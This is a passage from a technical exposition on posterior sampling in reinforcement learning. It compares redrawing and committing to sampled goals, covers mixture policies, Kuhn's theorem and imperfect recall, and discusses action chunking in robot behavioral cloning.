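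Comparisons of the schedules conflict. Theocharous and colleagues found that TSDE did much worse than DS-PSRL in the 50-position river where the two models agreed near the start. TSDE redrew 315 times in 10,000 steps, while DS-PSRL redrew 14 times. TSDE's second condition probably contributed, because it counts the first use of any action in any state as a doubling from zero. TSDE therefore redraws most often in unfamiliar states, where an agent needs a sustained plan. But Xu and colleagues found that on the six-position river, TSDE and Continuing PSRL performed about equally well and both did much better than DS-PSRL. One bad draw can spoil a large part of a DS-PSRL run, because at step 10,000 it is still using the draw it made at step 8,192.

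Osband and Van Roy also suggest avoiding sudden changes of plan altogether. The agent would draw a new model at every step but act on a running average, such as 90% of the previous average plus 10% of the new draw, so its working model would change gradually.

If the posterior stays the same, the standard deviation of this running average is only about 23% of that of single draws, so the agent explores less unless the designer adds more noise. Averaging also works better for quantities like the strength of a current than for separate goals, because the average of "reach the left end" and "reach the right end" is a compromise that fits neither hypothesis.

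### Held samples in neural networks and language model agents

Large neural networks rarely have an exact posterior to sample from, so an approximation is used instead, such as the output heads of the bootstrapped networks described earlier. Xu and colleagues adapted that method to a river task without resets by giving the agent a 1% chance of switching heads at each step. The agent's average loss per step fell toward zero, but the loss of a standard network with random dithering did not.

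The original method did less well in later tests. In *Provable and Practical* (2023), the performance of bootstrapped networks fell quickly as the chain grew longer. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, because those agents trained for 100,000 steps, or about 917 episodes on a chain of 100 positions, while the original test allowed 2,000 episodes at every length. The heads also have to disagree about places the agent has not visited, which *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) encourages by adding a random neural network to each head as a prior.

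Another method adds random noise to the network's weights. The agent in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) keeps the same noise for a whole episode, so the same altered network chooses every action. This produces consistent behavior without a set of heads, and it worked well on the chain. But the noise is not a draw from a posterior over models, so PSRL's lemma doesn't apply.

Recent theory extends posterior sampling in other directions. Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati (2025), in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling*, sample estimates of each action's value instead of complete models. Their regret bound is within a factor of τ of the theoretical minimum. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (2026) proves that average regret also approaches zero in control problems with continuous, unbounded states.

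Language models can run PSRL explicitly. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (Arumugam and Griffiths, 2025) divides the work among three models. One writes a plausible hypothesis about the environment, and another acts as if it were true. The hypothesis stays in the acting model's instructions until the episode ends. After each episode, the third model revises a written summary of what the agent has learned.

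In their version of Wordle, the hypothesis is the hidden five-letter word and each letter is one decision. An agent that draws "crane" enters all five letters. If it redrew before every letter and alternated between "crane" and "slump", it would enter "clame", which can't be the answer if those are the only two candidates. The PSRL agent found hidden words and three-digit lock codes more efficiently than the other language model agents in the comparison.

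The sampling model did not always draw faithfully from the posterior. With five slot machines, it often just favored the machine with the most successes so far. Arumugam and Griffiths got closer to Thompson sampling by raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, above its usual value of 1. On a three-position river, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary PSRL with o1-mini, and it failed again on a longer river. Both models are far behind those of late 2026, so these failures may be out of date.

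*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the same three-part design as a template for other agents. In this design, ordinary program code controls when a new goal is sampled, so its success doesn't show that a language model would keep a goal without such code.

### Where the comparison with goals breaks down

PSRL's guarantees concern an unknown environment, but here the goal is unknown. This difference matters because an agent using PSRL gets new evidence about its environment at every step, when it observes where its action led and what reward it brought. Even Goo and Hong's theorem, which allows any prior, assumes that the agent observes these outcomes. Theocharous and colleagues also assume that the posterior narrows at a certain rate, which they describe as assuming the problem is learnable.

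A posterior over which goal training produced may stop narrowing once training ends. In CoinRun, an agent uncertain between "get the coin" and "run to the right" learns nothing more about its goal by playing without rewards or corrections. It sees where the coin is and where its moves lead, but both hypotheses predict those observations equally well.

Suppose two goals have posterior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the agent fails whenever it draws the wrong one. If the posterior is accurate, the chance of this is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. When the first episode reveals the true goal, as it does in the corridor, the expected number of failures is 0.18 in total. When no episode reveals anything, it is 180 in 1,000 episodes. Sampling brings no useful information in that case, and an agent that always pursued the likelier goal would fail only 100 times on average.

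The lemma still applies because it requires only an accurate posterior and a fair draw. The sampled goal and the true goal therefore have the same distribution in every episode, whether or not the agent learns anything. An agent that keeps its draw also still behaves consistently within an episode, but it loses the guarantee that its mistakes will become rarer.

Episodes also limit the damage from a bad draw in PSRL, because the environment resets. In Osband and Van Roy's "heaven and hell" example, which has no resets, the agent's first action leads permanently either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step or to one that gives none. The agent can't tell which action leads where until it is too late to switch, so no algorithm can keep its expected regret over T steps below T/2.

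If the evidence never arrives, changing how often the agent samples a goal doesn't reduce the expected number of failures either. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected number over 1,000 episodes is 180 whether the agent draws one goal for all of them or redraws for each. With a single draw, it has an 18% chance of failing every time and otherwise never fails. If it redraws for each episode, it fails about 100 times when the likelier goal is the true one and about 900 times when it is not.

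## What the Bayesian predictive distribution over policies implements

An agent can also act on a posterior over goals without sampling a goal. Before each decision, it averages the action probabilities of the goals' policies and samples an action from the result, which is called its *predictive distribution*. This agent never takes the door, because neither policy does. The earlier agent, which always took the door, averaged the values of outcomes instead of policies.

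If an agent averages again before every decision and applies Bayes' rule to the whole sequence of actions, its behavior has exactly the same probabilities as that of an agent that draws one goal and keeps it for the episode. It therefore doesn't waver between goals as an agent using fixed-weight resampling does.

### From whole sequences to single actions

Take an episode of T actions, a₁ to a_T, and write h_t for the history just before action t. Under goal g, the probability of the whole sequence is a product with one factor per action:

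P_g(a₁…a_T) = π_g(a₁ | h₁) × π_g(a₂ | h₂) × … × π_g(a_T | h_T).

Averaging over the posterior gives

P(a₁…a_T) = Σ w(g) P_g(a₁…a_T), where the sum runs over all goals.

This formula describes per-episode sampling. The agent draws a goal g with probability w(g), then follows that goal's policy until the episode ends, which produces the sequence with probability P_g.

An agent without a drawn goal has to produce the same sequences one action at a time. The probability of the next action, given the earlier ones, is the probability of the longer sequence divided by that of the shorter one:

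P(a_t | h_t) = Σ w(g) P_g(a₁…a_t) / Σ w(g) P_g(a₁…a_{t−1}).

Each term in the numerator equals the matching term in the denominator times π_g(a_t | h_t). The ratio is therefore a weighted average of the policies:

P(a_t | h_t) = Σ w_t(g) π_g(a_t | h_t), with w_t(g) = w(g) P_g(a₁…a_{t−1}) / Σ w(g′) P_g′(a₁…a_{t−1}).

The *history-weighted mixture* differs from the formula for fixed-weight resampling only in that its weights change with t. They follow Bayes' rule, with the agent's own earlier actions as the data. The product of the mixture's one-step probabilities equals the posterior average over whole sequences, because each denominator cancels the numerator of the previous factor.

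Only the agent's choices change the weights on the goal hypotheses. Every hypothesis gives the same probability to what the environment does after a given action, so those probabilities cancel.

Fixed-weight resampling uses the same first prediction but skips the update, so the agent no longer follows the posterior average over sequences. This holds even if, as some people would argue, an agent's own actions aren't evidence about its goal.

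### Two goals with occasional slips

Suppose the policy for "reach the left end" steps left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and the policy for "reach the right end" does the reverse. Each goal starts with weight 0.5, so the probability of stepping left first is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

A step left is nine times as probable under the left goal as under the other, so after the agent steps left, the left goal's weight rises to 0.9. The probability of a second step left is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. With fixed-weight resampling, it stays at 0.5.

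| Actions so far | Weight of the left goal | Chance that the next step is left | The same chance with fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| L L | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.5 |
| L L L | 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.5 |
| L R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L L R | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The sequence left-left has probability 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Drawing a goal once gives the same probability. Half the time the agent draws the left goal and goes left twice with probability 0.81, and half the time it draws the right goal and goes left twice with probability 0.01, which averages to 0.41. Right-right also has probability 0.41, and the two mixed sequences have probability 0.09 each. With fixed weights, all four sequences have probability 0.25.

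Each step left multiplies the odds on the left goal by nine, and each step right divides them by nine. The agent can therefore store just the number of left steps minus the number of right steps, instead of its whole history.

The gap becomes very large over ten steps. In the corridor whose ends are ten steps from the start, an agent that keeps one goal reaches an end only if it never slips, which happens in about 35% of episodes. The history-weighted mixture reaches an end equally often, but fixed-weight resampling does so in only 0.2% of episodes.

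### The general theorem

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, prove the equivalence for any finite set of agents in any environment. They start from sortition, or filling public offices by lottery, and imagine an agent that picks one of several others at random at the start of an interaction and then acts as that agent throughout.

An ordinary program can do this by storing its choice in memory. But in the abstract theory they work in, an agent is a function that turns a history into action probabilities. It has no private memory or random number generator, so it isn't obvious that any such function can imitate the lottery. For comparison, they describe a program that is easy to write but has no counterpart in the theory. It checks the computer's clock when it starts, then plays as one agent in the morning and another in the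 afternoon.

The lottery does have one. Write P_i(h) for the probability that agent i would choose the actions in history h, given the observations and rewards in it. After history h, the *mixture agent* takes action y with probability

Σ w_i P_i(hy) / Σ w_i P_i(h),

which is the ratio derived above. If the denominator is zero, the mixture agent chooses uniformly among all actions. That exception covers histories the mixture could never produce by itself, such as a left followed by a right when neither policy ever slips.

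They prove by induction on history length that the mixture agent's probability for every history is the weighted average of the original agents' probabilities.

1. For the empty history, every agent's probability is 1. The weights add up to 1, so the average is 1 too.
2. Adding an observation and a reward changes no agent's probability of having chosen its actions, so both sides stay equal.
3. Adding an action y multiplies the mixture's probability for h by the ratio above. By assumption, the probability for h was Σ w_i P_i(h), which cancels the denominator and leaves Σ w_i P_i(hy). If the probability for h was zero, both sides stay at zero.

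The mixture's expected reward in any environment is therefore the weighted average of the agents' expected rewards. Alexander and colleagues value this because combining two agents then can't compound their weaknesses.

Fixed-weight resampling, unlike the predictive distribution, is not guaranteed to match the average performance of the policies it draws from. With perfect policies, it does far worse than that average in the ten-step corridor and far better in the game with two buttons.

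### Kuhn's theorem and the need for memory

In 1953, the mathematician Harold Kuhn proved a closely related result in game theory about two ways for a player to randomize. A player using a *mixed strategy* randomly draws a complete plan before the game and follows it, while a player using a *behavior strategy* randomizes separately at each decision. Kuhn showed that if the player has *perfect recall*, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavior strategy, one that reaches each point in the game with the same probability. Perfect recall means that the player remembers everything it knew and chose at its earlier moves.

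Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that Kuhn also proved the converse, which most textbooks omit. If every mixed strategy in a game has an equivalent behavior strategy, the players must have perfect recall.

Kuhn's complete plans are deterministic, but a policy that sometimes slips is already a behavior strategy. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* (2010) calls drawing one such policy at the start a general strategy. Kuhn's equivalence extends to general strategies as long as the player can observe its own actions.

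The theorem guarantees only that some behavior strategy matches a given draw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) shows how to find it by weighting every strategy at each decision by the probability that its own choices would have led there. The history-weighted mixture uses these same weights.

Fixed-weight resampling is also a behavior strategy, but it corresponds to a different initial draw. In the ten-step corridor with perfect policies, it is equivalent to drawing one of the 1,024 possible sequences of steps at the start, all equally likely, and following it to the end. In that sense, an agent that redraws its goal at every step also commits to a plan, but most of the 1,024 plans it could draw are aimless, and the posterior contains only two.

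Poker programs have used the equivalence. Steinberger (2019), in *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trains a series of neural networks, each of which defines a strategy, and wants the program to play their weighted average. The program can either draw one network at the start of a game and use it throughout, or compute the history-weighted average at every decision. Steinberger proves that both methods reproduce the average strategy exactly if the networks are accurate, and that an opponent can't tell from the play which method the program uses.

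Drawing one network takes the same amount of computation per move however many networks there are. Computing the average requires running all of them on the decisions so far, which typically takes a few seconds on an ordinary processor. For an agent with thousands of goal hypotheses, drawing one would produce the same behavior with less computation.

#### Forgetting one's own moves

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows how the theorem fails in a two-move game with one player who lacks perfect recall. The target is to reach the first and last of four outcomes half the time each, and never the other two.

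In the corridor, the agent should go left-left or right-right with equal probability. If it forgets its first step before taking the second, it goes left with probability p on the first step and q on the second, where q can't depend on what it did first. Left-right then has probability p(1 − q), which must be zero, so either p = 0 and left-left never happens, or q = 1 and right-right never happens. A forgetful agent can be consistent by always going left, but then it never pursues one of its goals.

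A goal drawn at the start would solve the problem, because the drawn goal serves as a memory. *How do we remember the past in randomised strategies?* describes the draw as hidden information that the player can later use to coordinate its moves. In one of its games, the player Eve can't observe her past moves, so if she randomizes move by move, her choices can depend only on how many moves she has made. If she instead draws a plan made of the pairs *aa* and *bb*, each pair gives her an even chance of reaching her target whatever her opponent does. A failed pair returns her to the start, so she eventually succeeds with probability 1.

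Committed behavior therefore requires the agent to remember either the drawn goal or enough past actions to reconstruct the weights. The current state can replace this memory if it records what the agent has done.

#### The absent-minded driver

An agent may even forget whether it has already acted. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who leaves a bar late at night and must take the second exit from a highway to get home. Home is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area worth 0, and a driver who misses both exits ends up at a motel worth 1. The driver can't tell the exits apart or remember whether they have already passed one.

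A driver who draws one of two policies, "always exit" or "always continue", for the whole trip never gets home, because the first takes the first exit and the second misses both. The average payoff is at most 1. Tossing a coin at each exit gets the driver home a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 1.25. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) gives the average payoff as x² + 4x(1 − x) when the driver continues with probability x at each exit. The maximum is 4/3, at x = 2/3.

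So randomizing at each exit can produce a result that no single draw between the policies can. The reverse is also true. An even draw between the two policies leads to the disastrous area half the time and the motel half the time, but never home. Randomizing at each exit can't match that, because a driver who sometimes exits and sometimes continues has some chance of getting home.

The history-weighted mixture can't be implemented here. At the second exit, "always exit" should have weight zero because the driver has already continued once, but the driver doesn't know that. A driver who did would know this was the second exit and could take it to collect the full 4.

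Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following work by John Isbell in 1957, that randomizing at each decision can beat every fixed plan only when the decision maker cannot tell apart two points on the same path. The advantage of redrawing in the button game is consistent with this result, because a fixed plan that pressed each button five times would have done even better, but neither goal's policy was that plan.

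They also argue that the example is a paradox. The driver's best plan without randomizing is to continue, for a payoff of 1. But on reaching an exit, the driver thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems to be worth 2. The driver then wants to abandon the plan without having learned anything unexpected. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry agree that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ, but they deny any inconsistency. Either way, the puzzle arises only because the driver has lost track of past moves, so it doesn't arise for an agent with a complete record of its actions.

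### One-step and joint predictions

Before the agent has acted, the history-weighted mixture and fixed-weight resampling give the same probabilities for the next action, because the weights haven't changed yet. In the 0.9 example, as in the original corridor, they also give the same probabilities for any later step considered alone. They differ there only in the *joint* distribution, which gives the probability of several steps together.

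Wen, Osband and colleagues illustrate this with a coin in *From Predictions to Decisions* (2021). One forecaster thinks the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 on every toss. Another thinks the coin always lands the same way, and gives probability 2/3 to heads. Both give a single toss a 1/3 chance of tails. The first gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1/3. With perfect policies and goal weights of 2/3 and 1/3, fixed-weight resampling produces the same joint predictions as the first forecaster, and per-episode sampling produces the same ones as the second.

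The literature on joint predictions distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that remains no matter how much data we collect, like the toss of a fair coin. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can remove it. In the 0.9 example, uncertainty about which goal applies is epistemic and the slips are aleatoric. A 50% chance of going left could come from either kind, and we can't tell which from a single prediction.

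*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck. A standard network gives each label a probability of 50%. Multiplying its outputs to predict two people's labels jointly gives every pair of labels a probability of 25%. That is right if people disagree about the drawing. If everyone would give the same label but the network hasn't learned which, the two matching pairs should have 50% each. The paper's networks take an extra random input that stays the same across all the predictions. Averaging over this input after multiplying the predictions restores the dependence between labels, much as keeping one goal makes an agent's actions depend on one another.

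They also show that a network can make nearly perfect one-step predictions and still support decisions no better than random guessing, whereas accurate joint predictions lead to near-optimal decisions. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) found that some popular Bayesian deep learning methods predicted single outcomes accurately but did poorly on joint predictions.

#### What freezing the first prediction costs

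*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice in sequence models. In *one-step inference*, the model predicts every future outcome from the data it had at the start. In *multi-step inference*, it generates one outcome, adds it to its data, and then predicts the next. If the outcomes are actions, one-step inference is fixed-weight resampling and multi-step inference is the history-weighted mixture.

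They prove that, for a model with correct probabilities, one-step inference loses information equal to a sum of *mutual informations*. Each term measures how much the outcomes generated so far help to predict the next one. For the first two steps of the 0.9 example, the loss is 0.32 bits.

That figure also measures how easily an observer could tell the rules apart. If the agent keeps one goal, each two-step episode multiplies the odds of that explanation over fixed-weight resampling by about 1.25 on average (2 to the power 0.32). It takes around 21 such episodes to reach odds of 100 to 1. A ten-step episode provides about 4.3 bits of evidence, so a single one typically gives odds of about 20 to 1.

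Mittal and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling based only on one-step predictions can keep losing reward at a constant rate. For example, an agent may know that a slot machine pays 1 on average, with noise of standard deviation 1, and that the alternative pays nothing. If the agent simulates a single payout and plays only when it is positive, it will decline to play 16% of the time, however long it continues. If it simulates a long series of payouts and averages them, the noise cancels. In experiments with transformers, the neural network design behind most language models, multi-step inference cut regret by up to 60% on a two-armed slot machine problem. It also cut the data needed nearly tenfold on a task where the model chose which examples to have labeled.

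Wen and colleagues give a related example with K actions. All but one give a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability on each try. The last either always gives 1 or always gives 0, with equal probability, so trying it once reveals which. The one-step prediction is 50% for every action, so an agent that relies on it has to search through a number of actions proportional to K. An agent that uses joint predictions can identify the informative action immediately.

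One-step predictions for *every possible history* completely determine the joint distribution, as the derivation above showed, but reusing the first prediction at every step does not recover it. Wen and colleagues prove a version of the first result for a model that keeps only a running summary of its data. If the model's next-step predictions stay nearly perfect as data arrive, the summary must retain nearly all the information in past data about the joint distribution of the future. In the 0.9 example, an agent that discarded its count of lefts minus rights would already be wrong about the second step.

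### When the agent appears to commit

An agent that follows the history-weighted mixture never draws a goal, but an observer will see it settle on one. With perfect policies, this happens at the first action where the goals require different moves. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "run to the right" might require the same moves for most of a level, and those moves leave the weights unchanged. If the path then forks, with the coin one way and the right-hand wall the other, the agent takes each branch with the probability of the corresponding goal, and the other goal's weight drops to zero. An agent that drew its goal at the start or at the fork would behave identically, so an observer can't tell from behavior before the fork whether the agent has chosen yet.

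With more than two goals, the agent can commit to one in stages. Suppose goals A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At the first fork, A and B require going left and C requires going right. The agent goes left with probability 0.8. Going left eliminates C and raises A's weight to 0.625 and B's to 0.375. If A and B require different actions at the next fork, the agent follows A with probability 0.625. Overall, it follows A with probability 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, which is A's original weight.

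When the policies are noisy, commitment builds up gradually and can reverse. In the 0.9 example, one goal reaches a weight of 99% after 3.7 steps on average. If the policies chose their preferred direction only 60% of the time, it would take about 59 steps. The chance of a second left after a first would then be only 0.52, so in short episodes an observer would struggle to distinguish the agent from one that draws a new goal at every step.

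Even an agent fully committed to the left goal sometimes chooses another action. However many times it has gone left, the probability that it does so again never exceeds 0.9, because the left goal's own policy assigns left a probability of at most 0.9.

Each action can change the goals' weights, but on average the weights stay the same. After one left, the left goal has weight 0.9. The next step is left with probability 0.82, which raises the weight to 0.988, or right with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.5. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible weights average 0.9. This holds for any set of goals, so acting alone doesn't raise a goal's probability on average. A goal that starts with a weight of 0.1 eventually determines the agent's actions in about one long episode in ten, provided its policy keeps differing from the others.

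A *martingale* is a process whose expected next value equals its present value. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) bases a method of statistical inference on this property. A model generates future data one item at a time and updates its predictions after each item. After enough items, the data determine the unknown parameter, whose value has exactly the posterior distribution. The agent's actions likewise amount to a gradual draw from the posterior. In the 0.9 example, the share of left steps settles at 90% in half of very long episodes and at 10% in the other half. With fixed-weight resampling, it always settles at 50%.

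*Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) turns this into an algorithm. A sequence model fills in all the outcomes the agent hasn't observed, one after another, and the completed record serves as the posterior sample, so the agent needs no explicit list of hypotheses.

The commitment lasts until the agent resets its weights. If the agent restores the original posterior at the start of each episode, it matches an agent that draws one goal per episode. If it carries the weights over, it matches an agent that keeps its first draw through all later episodes.

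An agent that never draws a goal can match one that redraws its goal with probability p before each new step by partially resetting its weights. It updates the weights on its last action, then moves them a fraction p of the way back to the original posterior. With p = 0.1 in the 0.9 example, the chance of a second left is 0.79 instead of 0.82, and the left goal's weight never rises above about 94%, however many lefts the agent takes in a row.

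## Policies that see only the current state

An agent with no record of its own actions can't calculate the history-weighted mixture. Many trained policies have no such record, because they choose each action from the current state and sometimes the time. Such an agent can still adjust its weights on the goals, because the current state is also evidence about which goal it has been pursuing. For example, an agent three positions left of the start of the corridor has probably been heading for the left end.

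The *state-weighted mixture* uses only this evidence. Suppose that each goal's policy also depends only on the state and the time. Write P_g(s, t) for the probability that an agent pursuing goal g from the start of the episode would be in state s at time t. The weight of g in that state at that time is

w(g | s, t) = w(g) P_g(s, t) / Σ w(g′) P_g′(s, t), where the sum runs over all goals,

and the probability of action a is Σ w(g | s, t) π_g(a | s, t).

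In the corridor, the agent's position already shows everything that the history-weighted mixture needs to know, so the state-weighted mixture behaves identically there.

### Equal visits at every step

Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, proved that for any rule for choosing actions, however much of the history it uses, there is a *memoryless* rule that takes each action in each state as often at each time as the original rule does. A memoryless rule depends only on the state and the time.

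To construct the memoryless agent, let d(a | s, t) be the probability that the original agent takes action a, given that it is in state s at time t. In state s at time t, the memoryless agent takes action a with probability d(a | s, t). The proof goes forward one step at a time.

1. Both agents start in the same state.
2. If both agents have the same chance of being in each state at time t, they also have the same chance of being in state s and taking action a, because both take it with probability d(a | s, t).
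3. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so both agents have the same chance of being in each state at time t + 1. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat until the episode ends.

If the original agent draws a goal at the start and keeps it, d(a | s, t) is the state-weighted mixture. By Bayes' rule, w(g | s, t) is the probability that the agent drew goal g, given that it is in state s at time t.

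When the total reward is a sum of rewards for single state-action pairs, its expected value depends only on how often each pair occurs at each time. The state-weighted mixture and per-episode sampling therefore earn the same expected reward, whichever goal defines the rewards. Mansour extends this result to discounted rewards and long-run averages in *The Return Function*, but points out that the memoryless rule may have to randomize even if the original did not. For example, suppose an agent turns left if a light was red earlier, which happens half the time. A memoryless agent that can no longer see the light has to toss a coin to turn left equally often.

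The theorem does not cover whole sequences of actions. Matching those generally takes a rule that uses the history, such as the history-weighted mixture.

### Red and blue halves

Suppose an agent takes either a red half or a blue half of a token in each of two rounds. In the second round, the state shows only that it is the second round. There are two possible goals, each with weight 1/2. One goal's policy always takes red, and the other's always takes blue.

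Both goals lead to the same second-round state with probability 1, so that state is no evidence about the goal and the weights stay at 1/2.

| Halves taken | Per-episode sampling | State-weighted mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Red, blue | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue, red | 0 | 1/4 |
| Blue, blue | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If each red half is worth one point, both agents score one point on average, as the theorem requires. The agent that keeps its goal scores two points or none, while the memoryless agent scores one point half the time.

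Suppose that only a complete token, with two halves of the same color, has value. The agent that keeps its goal always completes one, but the memoryless agent does so only half the time. The theorem doesn't apply, because the value of the second half depends on a choice that the state doesn't record. Over ten rounds, the memoryless agent takes the same color every time in one of every 512 episodes, the same rate at which fixed-weight resampling reaches an end of the corridor.

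Recording the first choice in the state solves the problem. An agent pursuing red always holds a red half in the second round, and an agent pursuing blue never does. The weight of the red goal is therefore 1 whenever the agent holds a red half, so the agent takes red again. The theorem now also covers the reward for a complete token, because "take red while holding red" is a single state-action pair.

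In a physical environment, the current state may reveal an earlier choice for only part of an episode. A robot that passes an obstacle on the left can tell from its position which route it took, but only until the left and right routes meet again. If a second obstacle follows, a robot without memory chooses a side independently of its first choice.

### Losing the clock

Many policies in robotics use only the current state, not the time. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) proves a version of the theorem for them. A policy that depends only on the state can match any agent's discounted visits to each state-action pair, where the weight on a visit shrinks by a constant factor with each step. It may not match the visits at each time step, so it can do worse than the agent when there is a deadline.

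*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a line of n positions. A demonstrator starts at a random position, picks a direction by coin flip and keeps going, so it always reaches an end within n steps. When the line is long, a policy that imitates the demonstrator but sees only the current position reaches an end within n steps with probability 1 − e^(−2), about 86%.

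Most demonstrators who pass through a position near the right end are moving right, because more of the possible starting points lie to its left. The imitator therefore tends to move outward near the ends but wavers near the middle. Its average outward drift is proportional to its distance from the middle, so that distance grows about 7.4-fold (e²) in n steps. About 14% of starting positions are less than 1/7.4 of the way from the middle to an end, and from these the imitator runs out of time before reaching an end.

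With a clock, the imitator would always arrive. It might still change direction early on, but after about n/2 steps, every position it could occupy is consistent with only one direction.

### Mixing policies in apprenticeship learning

Apprenticeship learning has used a single draw at the start of each episode since Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They wanted a program to perform as well as a human expert without being told the expert's reward function. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just collided or is in the middle lane. A policy's expected reward is then the same weighted sum of the expected discounted totals of those features, so a policy that matches the expert's totals performs as well as the expert whatever the weights are.

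Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. When the margin is small enough, it mixes the policies so that their average totals are close to the expert's. They stress that the mixed agent draws one policy at the start and keeps it, rather than drawing again at every step. With k features, a mix of k + 1 policies is enough.

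The guarantee concerns averages, so a single episode may look nothing like the expert's. Suppose the expert spends half of every trip in the left lane. An equal mixture of "always drive on the left" and "always drive on the right", sampled once per trip, has the same lane totals on average. The agent then never changes lanes during a trip, although the expert does, and both earn the same expected total under an additive reward.

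A designer can also convert the mixture into a single randomized policy. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) cites a theorem by Syed, Bowling and Schapire that such a policy can have the same value as drawing one policy from the mixture at the start. The conversion has to average how often the policies visit each state-action pair, and doing this at each time gives the state-weighted mixture. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) explains that averaging the policies themselves can change the expected reward, because reward is not generally linear in the policy. Fixed-weight resampling averages the policies in this way, using the same weights in every state.

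### Robots that learn from several demonstrators

The same problem arises in behavioral cloning, where a network learns to predict a human demonstrator's action from the robot's current observation. Demonstrators often have different styles, and *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) notes that a dataset may contain several equally valid ways of continuing from the same state. If a memoryless network learned the data perfectly, it would choose each action as often as the demonstrators did in that state. The resulting policy is a state-weighted mixture that doesn't depend on the time step, with demonstrators in place of goals. It can begin a task in one person's style and continue in another's.

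The usual remedy is *action chunking*. The network predicts a sequence of future actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the network predicts again. Each chunk can follow one style throughout. In the ten-round version of the token game, an agent that chose two halves at a time would take ten of the same color in 1 episode in 16 instead of 1 in 512. If it chose five at a time, it would do so in half of all episodes.

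Nearly all leading robot policies now use chunking, and it works very well, but Lazzati and colleagues found that commitment explains little of its success. They tested simulated robots on Libero-90, a set of 90 tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. One comparison isolates commitment by pairing a chunking robot, which draws ten actions together from one observation, with a robot that uses observations of the same ages in the same order but draws each action separately.

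| Task | One action from the current observation | Ten actions drawn together | Ten actions drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 93.5% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 96.8% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 85.2% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 75.2% |

Drawing the actions separately did not hurt performance on any task. However, the networks in these experiments rarely had more than one way of acting in a given situation, so separate draws would usually have agreed. The results show that chunking has large benefits besides commitment, but they provide little evidence about robots that have several plans to choose from.

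### Where the gains from chunking come from

Lazzati and colleagues trace part of the gain to pauses. When people opened a drawer, they stopped at the handle for several steps before pulling. A memoryless policy has no record of how long it has waited. If the demonstrators always wait ten steps, the data contain ten waits for every pull, so the policy learns to pull with probability 1/11 at each step. It waits ten steps on average, but 9% of the time it pulls immediately, and 15% of the time it waits at least 20 steps. A policy that acts on an older observation can reproduce the pause, because that observation shows the hand still approaching the handle.

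Acting on older observations also slows the growth of errors. In a worst case that Lazzati and colleagues construct, a memoryless robot moves further off course the further it has already strayed. Over 20 steps, a small initial error grows about a million-fold for this robot, but 120-fold for one that looks only every ten steps. Lazzati and colleagues also prove that a policy acting on delayed observations has the same upper limit on its losses as a chunking policy, even though it makes a new decision at every step. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) had shown earlier that fairly short chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially in systems that are stable by themselves.

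On Libero-90, a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation five steps old succeeded 94.0% of the time, better than chunking. On Tool Hang, the best delayed policy succeeded only 51.6% of the time. Choosing the age of the observation at random before each action raised this to 71.8%, close to chunking's 75.2%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the improvement to an *ensemble* effect, in which predictions from observations of different ages have different errors, much like predictions from separately trained networks.

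They also trained actual ensembles of five networks. On Tool Hang, delayed policies that picked one of the five at random before every action succeeded 84.9% of the time, compared with 62.7% for policies that averaged the five networks' actions. All five networks had learned the same task from the same data, so this result is consistent with the earlier cases in which redrawing at every step did no harm.

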